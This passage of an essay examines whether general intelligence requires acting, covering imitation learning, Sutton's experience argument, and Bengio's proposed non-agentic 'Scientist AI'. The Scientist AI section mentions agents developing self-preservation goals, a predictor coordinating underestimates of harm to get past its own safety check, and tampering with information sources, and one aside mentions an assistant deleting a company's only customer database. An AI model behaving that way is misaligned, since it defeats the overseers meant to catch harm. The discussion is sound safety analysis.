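The records look the same either way, with a quarter of the patients in each combination of drug and recovery. But if doctors gave everyone the drug, half the patients would recover if the drug does nothing, and three quarters if the table is right. The drug would cure everyone in group 4, but the records don't show this because nobody in that group takes it, and records of another million patients wouldn't show it either.

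Records can even make a drug that is harmful on average look helpful. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, patients who took a drug survived much more often than those who didn't, because the doctors had been good at choosing the patients it would help. If everyone took it, only 25% of all patients would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that every set of causes has a rival of this sort, which would produce exactly the same observations but respond differently to an intervention. If the observed things are related at all, the rival can be a single hidden factor that controls all of them, while none of them affects any other. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) likewise finds that, without assumptions about the causes, observations never determine the effects of every intervention.

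But the assumption can be modest. If we know that each patient tossed a coin to decide whether to take the drug, we can rule out the table, because about half of group 4 would have taken the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't make causal inference impossible, and much of their work is about which assumptions are enough.

If a coin toss decides which patients get the drug, the hospital's records are also the records of an experiment, and someone who reads them can learn what the drug does without giving anyone a pill. The theorem therefore implies that somebody has to intervene, or already know something about the causes, but it doesn't have to be the learner. Scientific papers and repair manuals describe many interventions by other people, so this argument gives little support to the developmental reading, that a system must itself have interacted.

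### Copying an expert

The argument about mistakes is harder to answer in this way, because other people's records don't contain the learner's own mistakes.

Suppose an agent learns to drive by copying an expert. In the situations that the expert got into, it picks a different action only once in a thousand steps. But one wrong turn of the wheel may leave the car halfway onto the grass, where the expert never was, and the agent then has nothing to copy. Let ε be its error rate, and suppose that after its first mistake it is lost for good, with each step spent lost costing 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the expected cost over T steps as

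Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (T − t + 1),

where t runs from 1 to T. The first part of each term is the probability that the first mistake comes at step t, and the second part is the number of steps left, counting that one. The total is never more than T²ε. It grows with the square of T because a longer drive gives the agent more chances to make its first mistake and more time to be lost afterwards.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

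1. The expert drives, and the agent learns to copy the expert.
2. The agent drives, and the expert says what it should have done in each situation it got into.
3. The agent adds these answers to the earlier records and trains on all of them.
4. The agent and the expert repeat the second and third steps.

The agent now practises in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. If its error rate in those situations is ε, its extra cost compared with the expert is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Here are the costs when ε is 0.001 and u is 1:

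| Steps (T) | Copying, lost after the first mistake | Limit for copying (T²ε) | Limit after correction (uTε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 19 | 40 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1,000 | 1 |

Ross and colleagues used DAgger to train programs to steer a car in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros., and DAgger did better than earlier methods.

The advantage of correction depends on whether the learner can recover from a mistake. If an expert could get the car off the grass in three steps, u is about 3, and the limit for 100 steps is still only 0.3. If the car has gone over a cliff, u may be as large as the number of steps left, and correction guarantees no improvement over plain copying. The assistant that deletes a company's only customer database is closer to this second case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, in the worst case, no method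 that lets the learner consult an expert can improve on plain copying.

This is a better argument for acting than the one about causes. Nobody can know in advance which mistakes a particular learner will make, and the surest way to find out is to let it try. The takeover experiment with the badly managed investment fund is consistent with this, since some models that could keep a goal from the start couldn't return to it after another model had drifted from it.

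Still, the argument shows only that acting is useful, and how useful depends on ε and the number of steps. If ε were one in a million, the limit for plain copying over 100 steps would be 0.01, and correction would hardly matter. Records may also include experts getting out of trouble, which a learner can copy. An agent with a good world model could work out how to get off the grass without an example. The calculation applies most directly to an agent that can only imitate, in a long task where every step counts.

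### Learning to experiment from records

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argued in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that an agent could learn to be a scientist just by reading about earlier experiments, as long as it could do new experiments later. The agent can learn from records how to investigate and how to use what it finds. When it meets an unfamiliar set of causes, it can then run its own experiments to get the information that the records lacked.

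In the first test, five variables influenced one another in a pattern that changed from episode to episode. An agent could set any variable to a value and see how the others changed. It had five steps for experiments before it was told which variable to make as high as possible. An expert program intervened on each variable in turn, worked out the causes and took the best action. The learning agents never acted during training and learned only to predict the expert's next action in records of its work.

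Lampinen and colleagues made sure that D never influenced E in those training records, even indirectly, though the two might be correlated because something else influenced both. In the tests, the agents had to raise E, and D was the strongest influence on it. In the hardest version, the best action was to set D.

The agents still earned close to the highest possible reward. They might have done this with a shortcut, such as repeating whichever experiment had given the highest value of E. To check, the researchers compared the agents' choices with those of two shortcuts of this kind and two based on correlations. The agents' choices were much closer to the expert's than to any shortcut's.

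A second test had ten variables, but only five mattered in any episode, and a cue indicated which five. Some sets of five never came up in training. When the agents met these sets, they soon learned to experiment once on each variable that mattered and to leave the rest alone.

A third test used pictures of objects with different shapes, colours and textures. The agent earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in one of these respects, and had to find out which one counted. It could use a magic wand to change an object, for example by making it the only square, then pick it up to see whether a reward followed. Agents trained on records learned to do this with new combinations of features. They learned more readily if they also had to predict short explanations during training, such as that shape was the relevant feature and this object was the only square.

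Explanations helped even when the records alone could not show which feature determined the reward. In one set of records, the rewarded object was always the odd one out in shape, colour and texture at once. The agents were then tested with the odd shape, colour and texture on different objects. Those that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the odd shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the odd texture. Like the coin toss in the hospital, the explanations supplied information missing from the observations.

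Finally, the researchers gave a written version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. They showed it four worked examples, in which the relevant feature was always one of the same two. When the third feature was the relevant one in a new test, Chinchilla could discover this by experiment, but only if the examples had included explanations or reasoning.

Pearl argued that a system that learns only from observed data can learn only correlations, however clever its methods. Lampinen and colleagues reply that experimental results are still more than observations when someone else ran the experiment. This seems right, and it applies to language models, whose training text describes many experiments and repairs.

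The agents learned from records how to find out what affects E, but they found out by acting that D did. Follow-up experiments confirmed that they couldn't have learned this during the test just by watching. As with AdA, this learning took place in their memory of recent events. So the result counts against the view that an agent must practise experimenting before it can do it well, but it doesn't support the view that a general intelligence could manage without ever experimenting.

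The tests were also small. An environment of ten variables with no feedback between them is very different from an office, and the researchers tailored each agent's possible actions to its task. The episodes were short, so mistakes had little time to accumulate. Lampinen and colleagues expect agents with some active training to learn more robust strategies than agents trained only passively.

### The era of experience

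In 2025 David Silver, who had led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton argued that AI was about to depend much more on acting. According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, they divide recent AI into three eras. Programs like AlphaGo belong to an era of simulation, GPT-3 began an era of human data, and an era of experience began in 2024 with DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved mathematical problems at the level of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist. They expect future agents to have long streams of experience instead of short conversations, and to learn from rewards from the environment instead of people's opinions of their answers.

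Silver gave one reason in a talk in Heidelberg, which Physics World reports. He said that giving a machine the knowledge that people already have "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. That may be the deepest question for a scientist who wants to understand how intelligence arises, but it is a different question from whether a machine could be generally intelligent after learning from people. A child who learned everything from excellent teachers might be very clever without showing us how anybody first discovered what the child was taught.

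Sutton is more critical of language models. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said they mimic people instead of working out what to do. Patel replied that a system would need a world model to predict so much text, and that language models have the best ones anybody has made. Sutton disagreed with most of this. In Patel's later summary of Sutton's position, language models can't learn on the job after training, so making them larger won't help, and a system that could learn on the job wouldn't need a separate training phase.

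In July 2026, Sutton told a conference in Shanghai that learning from fixed collections of human data had reached its limit. As 金 (2026) reports in *强化学习之父* ("The Father of Reinforcement Learning"), he said that the best human data was running out, that language models had no goals and so couldn't judge their own behaviour, and that this way of building AI couldn't produce new knowledge.

Sutton expands on the last point in a talk covered by The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He argues that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the good ones. A generative model produces variations easily, he says, but its good outputs mostly resemble what people have already made, and it can't tell whether its new outputs are any good.

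The second step can make a large difference. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a correct proof on each attempt. If it can't recognise a correct proof, it has to pick an attempt to submit at random, so its chance of success stays at 1% however many it writes. If it can check each attempt, its chance of finding a correct proof in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%.

Sutton applies this criticism only to "ordinary" generative AI, models that don't evaluate their outputs while they work. He counts AlphaGo, AlphaProof and even Claude Code, a language model that writes programs and runs them, among the systems capable of true discovery. This restriction makes his argument much more plausible, but it also means the argument applies to few leading models. Developers now train nearly all leading language models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries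 things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and many of these models use tools that can test what they produce.

### Evidence from mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test Sutton's argument because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it, and a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language.

AlphaProof learned mostly from proofs it generated itself and tested with a formal checker. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more during training through "continual interaction with a formal proving system". Because it started with human proofs, it isn't an example of learning from experience alone.

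Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes a later and larger example, in which dozens of Claude agents, working under one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents' task was to turn a very long human argument into one with no gaps that a checker would reject. Feedback from a checker is part of that task. A rejected line, like a failed test in a program, shows an agent that something has to change and often where.

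Faisal reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their proof established something new, which is hard to reconcile with the broad claim that systems built on human data can only pass on what people already know. But it doesn't refute Sutton's narrower argument, because it wasn't the work of a purely generative model in his sense. Alpöge could evaluate the ideas Claude produced, as a person choosing among several generated pictures does in one of Sutton's examples, and Claude's training had included reinforcement learning as well as text prediction.

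A finished proof also doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because it looks the same whether its author learned to reason from textbooks or from millions of failed attempts. To measure that contribution, someone would have to give the same model the same hard problems before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools and human help.

Trial and error during training is also different from trial and error during work. In the calculation above, the model only has to discard its 499 failures, not learn from them. A model that had learned entirely from records could work this way too, as Lampinen and colleagues' agents did when they used the results of their experiments. If the checker contributed to a proof only in this way, then the model had to act to discover the proof, but not to become able to discover it.

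Mathematics is also unusual because whether a proof is correct follows from the proof and the axioms, so a system could in principle do all the checking internally. An assistant can't work out by thought alone whether a manager changed the refund period this morning. The results in mathematics are therefore good evidence that discovery needs evaluation, but weaker evidence that the evaluation has to come from outside the system.

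### Practice in artificial environments

For most work, unlike mathematics, developers who want agents to learn by trial and error have to build environments for them to practise in. Experiments with XLand and AdA suggested that more varied practice helps agents cope with unfamiliar tasks, at least inside the same simulated world.

An experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests that something similar holds for language models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes more than 1,800 artificial environments, each with tools and tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. The company used reinforcement learning to train a language model only on these tasks, then tested it on customer service and other work with tools. The model did substantially better than the version without this training. An earlier model given reinforcement learning only on programming and searching showed no such improvement.

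This is encouraging, because the model was tested in environments it hadn't trained in. But the comparison changed the kind of practice as well as its variety. Handling an artificial booking system is more like customer service than debugging is, so the model may have benefited from practising something similar to the test rather than from variety. To measure the effect of variety, an experiment could give models the same total amount of practice, spread over ten, a hundred or a thousand environments, and test them on work that resembles none of those environments.

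In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. Yet Sutton's own examples of true discovery include AlphaZero and GT Sophy, a program that races simulated cars, and both learned in artificial environments. A simulator of Go can be complete because the rules are the whole game, but a simulated office leaves out nearly everything, including whatever its designers didn't think of. How much these gaps matter depends on what an agent learns from the simulation. They will be serious if it learns how one invented company handles refunds, but may not be if it learns to look for the current rule and to be suspicious of drafts.

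### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton want agents that never stop learning mainly because of the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is always far more complex than the agent. If so, whatever the agent has learned is only an approximation. An approximation that suits current conditions will become less accurate as conditions change, so the agent has to keep updating it.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) answers the objection that a larger agent would need fewer updates by treating the agent as part of its environment. It illustrates the idea with Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. These simple rules allow patterns of cells to carry out any computation.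 An agent in such a world would be a finite pattern that receives inputs from the cells around it. However large the agent grew, it would still be smaller than the world and could observe only part of it.

They then propose *interactivity* as a goal for such an agent. An agent has high interactivity if its future behaviour is complex but still predictable from its past experience. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and argue that any agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

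The first half of this is convincing, because an agent is part of the world and so can't contain a complete copy of it. The second half depends heavily on the choice of goal. In their experiments, Lewandowski and colleagues measure interactivity by how much better an agent predicts when it keeps learning than when it stops, so an agent that stops learning automatically scores zero. An office assistant has other goals, and whether it has to keep learning to achieve them depends on what offices are like.

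The size of the world doesn't settle that question, because even a few fixed rules can be enough to get Simon's ant across a complicated beach. The hypothesis supports continued learning only where details an agent has left out keep turning out to matter. This is probably true of most jobs that last for months. A new assistant can't know which supplier always delivers late or which manager makes jokes that could be mistaken for instructions, and nobody will have written these things down.

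It is less clear that the agent's weights have to change. For the company's purposes, an assistant that keeps good notes and reads them at the right moment has learned about the late supplier. Notes work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, or for experience too extensive to read through before each decision. Current agents don't always use their notes even in easy cases, as the vending machine agent showed.

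The technology for the alternative isn't ready either. In Lewandowski and colleagues' experiments, ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain their interactivity, while simplified networks, whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs, did better as they grew. Sutton says that standard networks often lose old knowledge when they absorb new knowledge, or become less able to learn at all, though he thinks the first problem can be solved. His proposed OaK design would have an agent start with no specialist knowledge and build everything from its actions, observations and rewards. He admits that nobody can build it yet, and that AGI may take another five, ten or twenty years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, "Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton").

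### How much acting is necessary

The developmental reading is false if taken strictly, because a copy of a trained model's weights will be as competent as the original even though the copy has never done anything. A defender can reply that some process had to produce the original weights. The more plausible claim is that any process that produces a general intelligence for the first time must include a lot of acting in complex environments.

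Even this claim is doubtful in principle, because a system can learn from others' records. The theorem about causes allows a learner to rely on other people's interventions, and Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned from records how to carry out new interventions successfully. A defender could point out that the people who made the records had acted. That is true, but it concerns what the system's teachers did rather than how the system itself must learn.

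In practice, the case for acting is much stronger. Records don't show a learner its own mistakes, and developers have found it worth building thousands of artificial environments in which models can make them. I expect an agent that has never practised to be unreliable at long tasks, but this depends on current methods and error rates, and better methods could make practice less important. Practice also needn't take place in the real world. AlphaProof practised with a proof checker, which is a highly controlled environment.

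After release, though, an agent must learn some things by acting, however it was trained. It will meet facts that didn't exist during training, and it can learn many of them only by asking, looking or trying. An assistant that couldn't do this would fail in its first week at a new company. But this kind of learning is part of doing the job, and premise 3 of the four-step argument already requires it. So it supports the constitutive reading, that a general intelligence must be able to interact, more than it supports any claim about how the ability has to arise.

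## Whether a system that never acts could be generally intelligent

Suppose a mathematician has a stroke that leaves her awake but unable to move anything, even her eyes. She works on a proof in her head and follows the conversations at her bedside, but nobody can tell. If being generally intelligent meant actually interacting with an environment, she would have lost her general intelligence and would get it back on the day a doctor found a way to read her answers, which is very hard to believe.

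Philosophers have long cited paralysis as an objection to *behaviourism*, the view that having a mind consists in behaving, or tending to behave, in certain ways. McGinn (2023) suggests in *Consciousness, Paralysis, and Functionalism* that a conscious being might never have moved and might not even tend to move.

Something close to the mathematician's case happens in hospitals. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 353 adults with brain injuries, 241 of whom showed no visible response to spoken commands. But when the researchers asked them to do things like imagine playing tennis, 60 of the 241 responded in a brain scan or a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Following such a request takes language, attention and some memory, but far less than general intelligence. The method also misses many people, since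 it detected a response in only 43 of the 112 patients who visibly followed commands. So a lack of response, even in a scanner, is poor evidence that a person isn't thinking.

### Having an ability and using it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), people can have abilities they aren't using, much as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Its example is a trained tennis player who is miles from the nearest court and has no racquet. She has the *general* ability to serve, because she has learned how, but lacks the *specific* ability, because she can't serve here and now. The paralysed mathematician likewise has the general ability to run a department or plan a journey, even if she never does either again.

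An AI agent can be competent even if it never acts. Suppose a company installs a copy of a trained assistant, switches it on, and goes bankrupt before giving it a task. The idle assistant is still as competent as the copies at work elsewhere.

These two cases are enough to reject the strong form of the constitutive reading. "Must interact" has to be weakened to "must be able to interact", which is all the four-step argument supported. But almost anything could interact if we changed it enough, so we need some limit on the changes we allow.

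A fragile glass in thick packing wouldn't break if someone hit it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains, some philosophers think the packing only masks the glass's tendency to break when struck. Others think the glass's tendency is instead to break when struck without packing. On both views, we learn about the glass by imagining it without the packing. In the same way, we learn about a paralyzed mathematician by imagining that her muscles work.

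The entry also describes a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever something is about to touch it. You would get a shock if you touched the wire, even though it is dead until then. An untrained neural network would be similar if a laboratory's engineers quickly trained it for any task a customer requested. The network would succeed at the task, but only because the engineers would first make it competent, whereas the idle assistant needs no such training.

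So it seems fair to imagine a system with working connections to the world, and with a goal if it lacks one, but not with additional skill. This rule is easy to apply to the mathematician and the idle assistant. It is harder to apply to a version of McGinn's being that proves deep theorems but has never made a decision, and wouldn't start making them if it had arms. Under premise 1, this being isn't generally intelligent, because it can't pursue goals in an environment, but it is extremely intelligent if intelligence is abstract thinking, as Terman defined it. People who hold these two views could agree about everything the being can do, so no experiment would settle which view is right.

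### A machine with a reply to everything

General intelligence may require the ability to interact successfully, but the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that this ability isn't enough. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he imagines a team that writes down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's contributions make sense. A machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three lines.

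Block's machine can talk sensibly about anything for an hour. Its replies influence what the judge types next, and it responds sensibly to that, so it seems to meet all three basic conditions for meaningful interaction. But Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and stored it.

Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each one's moves in his game against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. His games look brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he plays. Block thinks, however, that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own rather than its designers', just as a child's is.

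Nobody could build Block's machine in practice. He arbitrarily assumes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, which makes 10^1500 possible strings. He also suggests storing only one reply to each remark, but if the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, the machine would still need replies for 10^750 sequences of remarks, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block replies that he is refuting a claim about what intelligence *is*, so the machine only has to be logically possible.

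Some people agree that the machine is unintelligent but deny that its inner workings are the reason. *Behaviorism and psychologism* blames its linguistic behaviour instead. But it is hard to find a flaw in that behaviour that shows a lack of intelligence. The machine can't report this morning's news, but neither can a castaway. If the judge mentions the news, the machine's later replies can reflect it, because the stored conversations include the judge's remarks. The machine runs out of replies after an hour, when a person could carry on, but Block points out that the programmers could store conversations longer than a human life.

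Under premise 1, a general intelligence has to cope with conditions nobody prepared it for. Block's machine never faces any, because its programmers prepared it for every possible conversation. So it fails this definition because of how it acquired its replies, even if they are perfect. Accepting this means accepting most of Block's point, because we then can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system is generally intelligent.

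The concession matters less for machines that someone could build. They can't store a reply to everything, so one that does well in a wide range of unfamiliar conditions must be working out much of what it does. Newell and Simon's account of intelligence includes the need to avoid impossibly large searches. Block objects that this is a condition on how a machine works inside, which is true, but the condition is very mild.

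Block also tries to avoid the impossible list by imagining a machine that predicts someone's behaviour by calculating the movement of every particle in her body. He still denies that the machine is intelligent. But unlike a list of replies, a simulation that detailed would reproduce the steps of her reasoning, so it is much less clear that nothing in it would be thinking.

### Scientist AI

A system that only answers questions is a more practical test of the constitutive reading. The most developed plan for one is "Scientist AI", which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They want a system that understands the world without trying to change it, because they worry that highly capable agents will develop goals, such as self-preservation, that bring them into conflict with people.

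In their account, agency has three parts: intelligence, *affordances* (the range of actions available to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). A program that estimates the probability that an email is spam isn't goal-directed, but it would have a preference if its designers made it give spam twice as much weight. A Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have very few affordances and no goals.

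One part of the Scientist AI would generate theories that might explain the available data. The other part would use these theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Each theory gets a weight proportional to

2^(−L) × P(data | theory),

where L is the theory's length in bits and the second term is how probable the theory makes the data. Each extra bit halves a theory's weight, as it does an environment's in Legg and Hutter's measure. The system's answer is an average of what the theories predict, so it should express doubt where good theories disagree.

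An ordinary language model first learns to predict what people write, true or not. A Scientist AI would instead treat most text as evidence that somebody made a claim, and then ask why they made it. Suppose 10% of new cold remedies work. Manufacturers call their remedy effective 95% of the time if it works and 80% of the time if it doesn't. When a manufacturer makes this claim, the probability that the remedy works rises only to

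(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 12%.

A system that imitated the advertisement would say that the remedy works.

The main differences from an agent are these:

| | Agent trained by trial and error | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Actions | Probabilities |
| Training favours | Actions with good results | Answers that fit a fixed set of data |
| Memory from one question to the next | Usually | None |
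| Who decides what to do | The agent | People, or a separate program |

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, to build such a system. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million dollars to LawZero (Fortin, 2026, *ALL IN 2026*). One planned use of the system is to monitor other AI models and block dangerous actions.

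The main technical progress in 2026 was a proof by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, that under certain assumptions training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get a harmful plan past its own safety check, a predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns should be rare, and training doesn't reward them because it doesn't depend on what happens after people receive an answer.

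The proof doesn't yet show that a capable system can work this way. The paper sets requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but gives no finished method for doing it. The proof also doesn't cover mistakes caused by missing data, or people using a safe predictor to cause harm. The theorem is therefore about a design, and nobody can yet test how competent the finished system would be.

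### Answers that affect the world

One objection is that a question-answering system does act, because people act on its answers. Suppose a bank has a 90% chance of failing if the system publishes a forecast of 90%, because customers will panic, but only a 5% chance if it publishes 5%, because they will stay calm. Either forecast would be accurate, so a system that preferred one outcome could make it more likely without making an error.

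Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem. They propose asking the system what would happen if its answer had no effect, for example because somebody deleted it immediately. A second copy of the system could then judge whether releasing the answer would do harm. This should stop the system from choosing between self-fulfilling predictions, but the answer could be wrong once released. If the bank would have a 40% chance of failing when nobody saw the forecast, and publishing that figure caused a panic, the figure would be too low. People would have to ask separately what publication would do.

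But a system can have effects without having a goal. Suppose a thermometer reads 30 degrees, so someone opens a window, and the reading falls. The thermometer is part of a feedback loop, but the person supplies the goal. If the window sticks, she will look for a fan because she still wants to cool the room, while the thermometer will keep showing the temperature.

A Scientist AI would be in a similar position. It has no memory between questions, so it can respond to the results of an earlier answer only if someone includes them in a later question. It also shouldn't try to make its own predictions come true, as a weather forecaster whose goal was accuracy might by seeding clouds after forecasting rain. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues wouldn't train the system to maximise its accuracy over time. If they succeed, the system will influence the world through people but won't pursue any goals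 in it.

### Choosing what to observe

Another objection is that a system that can't choose its observations will learn less. Suppose one lamp in a string of 1,024 is broken, and a test at the join between any two lamps shows which side the broken one is on. Someone who can choose where to test can find it in ten tests by halving the possibilities each time. Someone who receives results from joins picked at random will need about 1,500 on average, because identifying the broken lamp requires results from both joins next to it.

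However, the person who chooses the tests doesn't have to carry them out. A Scientist AI could suggest which join to test, and a technician could test it and report the result. Bengio and colleagues propose something like this for scientific research. The system would favour experiments with a high expected *information gain*, which is

H(result) − H(result | theory).

The first term is how uncertain the result is now, in bits, and the second is how uncertain it would be if we knew which theory was true. Suppose two theories are equally likely. In one experiment, a positive result has a 90% chance under the first theory and a 10% chance under the second. In another experiment, the chances are 60% and 40%. The first experiment is far better because its information gain is 0.53 bits, compared with 0.03 bits for the second.

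People would then run the chosen experiments and add the results to the data. This answers the objection in principle, and it fits the earlier evidence that a system can learn from records how to experiment. But it is slower. A coding agent can run hundreds of tests in an afternoon, while a system that needs a person to run each one might take weeks. In a job where conditions change every hour, its advice would be wrong by the time it arrived.

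Letting the system request experiments may also restore some of the agency the design is meant to remove, since its requests can affect the world. Bengio and colleagues mention the danger that the system will try to tamper with its sources of information, and they would exclude such tampering from the experiments it can consider.

### People and predictor together

If people supply the goals, carry out the actions and report the results, perhaps the general agent is the combination of people and predictor. This combination meets the conditions for meaningful interaction, but people would meet them without the predictor. A person with an encyclopedia is also a general agent, but that doesn't show that the encyclopedia is intelligent, and the same reasoning applies to the predictor.

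To find out how much the predictor contributes, we could replace the people with a simple program that has no intelligence of its own. Bengio and colleagues describe how to do this, as a warning. The program queries the system for what to do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next query, and repeats. If this setup could manage an unfamiliar office, nearly all the competence would have to come from the predictor, since the program only carries out its answers. People who followed every suggestion without thinking would also add very little, like Jones in his chess games.

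But this arrangement might fail because there can be too many plans to rate. If a task takes twenty steps, with ten possible actions at each, there are 10^20 possible plans, and a program that used the predictor to rate a million of them every second would need about three million years. The predictor therefore has to help find good plans as well as judge them. The 2026 design includes a component that proposes relevant statements to the predictor, which might help. But Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs, including for creative thought, in separate code that people can inspect. If that code had to be sophisticated, much of the system's competence would be in it, and the predictor alone would be more like a very good reference book than a general intelligence.

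### Fact and definition

The constitutive reading is still tenable as a claim about what a system could do if it had working connections to the world and a goal. To be generally intelligent, the system would have to be able to pursue many goals in complex environments and adjust to what happened, even if it never did so. A predictor that needed only a simple loop to do this would come very close to meeting this requirement without ever acting. Nobody can know whether a Scientist AI could be such a predictor until someone builds one and tries it.

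Even if the simple loop turned out to be enough, people could still disagree about whether the predictor was generally intelligent without it. Someone who thinks of general intelligence as knowledge and reasoning would probably say yes. Hendrycks and colleagues might hesitate, because memory is one of their ten abilities and the predictor starts afresh with every question. Steunebrink and colleagues would say no, since a system that does no work can't "work on command". They could all agree about what the predictor did on its own and in the loop, so more evidence about the predictor wouldn't end the disagreement.

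## The argument that computers cannot cope with open environments

Some critics of AI agree that a general intelligence must be able to cope with complex environments, and conclude that no computer will ever be generally intelligent. They think that no machine that runs on a program, however large or well trained, can cope with an *open* environment, where nobody can say in advance what will turn up.

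People who reject this conclusion may still accept part of the argument for it. *On the construction of artificial general intelligence* (2025), an article in a Frontiers journal, contrasts AI systems, which suit simple artificial environments, with animals and people, who evolved in an "infinitely complex" world. But it also proposes a way to build AGI, and it points out that any agent's model of its environment is simpler than the environment, so even people have to keep correcting theirs. To rule out machine intelligence, critics need to identify something that people can do in an open environment and computers can't.

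### New uses for old things

A screwdriver can tighten screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Each of these uses is an *affordance*, an opportunity that an agent's surroundings offer it. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that only living things can discover new ones:

1. A general intelligence must be able to find new affordances, as someone does who plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape.
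2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can work only with objects, properties and relations that its program already defines, at least implicitly, and with combinations of them.
4. So an algorithm can't find new affordances, and no computer that runs one can be generally intelligent.

The argument's main example is an engine block. It can serve as a paperweight, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, or crack coconuts on one of its corners, but you can't infer from its use as a paperweight that it can crack coconuts. In one scenario, a robot has to open a coconut with only an engine block. According to the argument, the robot might bump into a corner and register that it is hard and sharp, but it wouldn't know that this mattered. If the job took several steps, the robot would get no sign of progress until the coconut broke, so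 success would be "blind luck".

Premise 2 is plausible, but a robot doesn't need a list of everything an engine block can do. It only needs to find one use that works. A fixed program can also have an unlimited range of outputs. For example, a few lines of code can print every possible string of letters, starting with the shortest, and would eventually print a description of every use that anyone will ever describe. This isn't a practical way to work out how to open a coconut, but it shows that the difficulty lies in picking out good ideas rather than producing them.

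The weakest premise is the third, because it depends on what counts as already defined. Some planning programs do work from a list of categories that a programmer wrote, such as "breakable things". A learning program that starts with the pixels of an image, however, can form categories that nobody listed. Roli and colleagues reply that the algorithm and its training still define these implicitly. In that broad sense premise 3 may be true, but it may be just as true of people, whose genes, senses and upbringing limit which ideas they could ever have. As evidence that organisms escape such limits, they point to the inventive solutions of crows and mathematicians. When a computer surprises us, they put it down to our ignorance of how the computer works. (The mathematicians are a less convincing example now that AI systems have helped to prove new results.)

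The coconut robot also need not rely on luck. Suppose opening the coconut takes five steps, with ten possible actions at each. There are 100,000 possible sequences, and trying them all at one a minute would take about ten weeks. A robot with a good simulator that ran a thousand sequences a minute would need less than two hours. A robot that understood enough to recognise each useful step when it tried it would need at most fifty tries. With twenty steps, even the simulator would be far too slow, and the robot would have to rely on understanding.

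*Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh et al., 2026) describes a robot system that combines some understanding with simulated experiments. In one task, the robot can pull a distant object towards itself with a stick, and has to find a substitute for the stick among everyday objects. A model that handles text and images suggests features that might matter, such as the stick's length and the angle of its tip. The system then makes altered copies of the stick in a simulator, finds which changes make the task fail, and looks for an object with the features the task needs. If the chosen object doesn't work, the system can ask the model for more features and repeat the process.

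So the system doesn't start with a fixed list of relevant properties but discovers by experiment which ones matter. However, it needs a skill the robot has already learned, and the suggested features come from a model that learned from people. Akbulut and colleagues still call creative tool use an open problem.

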